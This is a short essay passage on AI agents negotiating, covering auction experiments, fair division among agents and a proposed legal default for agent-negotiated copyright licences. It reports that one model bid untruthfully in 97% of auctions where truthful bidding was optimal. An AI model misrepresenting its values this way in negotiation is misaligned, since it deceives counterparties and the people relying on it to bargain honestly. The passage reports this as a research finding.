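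A protocol can enforce the order of offers more easily than it can enforce honesty. In an auction where bidding one's true value is always the best strategy, one model bid truthfully every time and the other only 3% of the time. Attempts to have three agents divide things fairly succeeded in 4.2% of trials.

Law could provide a shared starting point. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, propose that agents negotiate copyright licences for creators and users within a system of legal rules, technical protocols and oversight. With a legal default, both sides would know what happens if they don't agree, which would remove one source of overconfidence. The default would also favour one side, so creators and AI companies would have reason to fight over it before their agents began negotiating.
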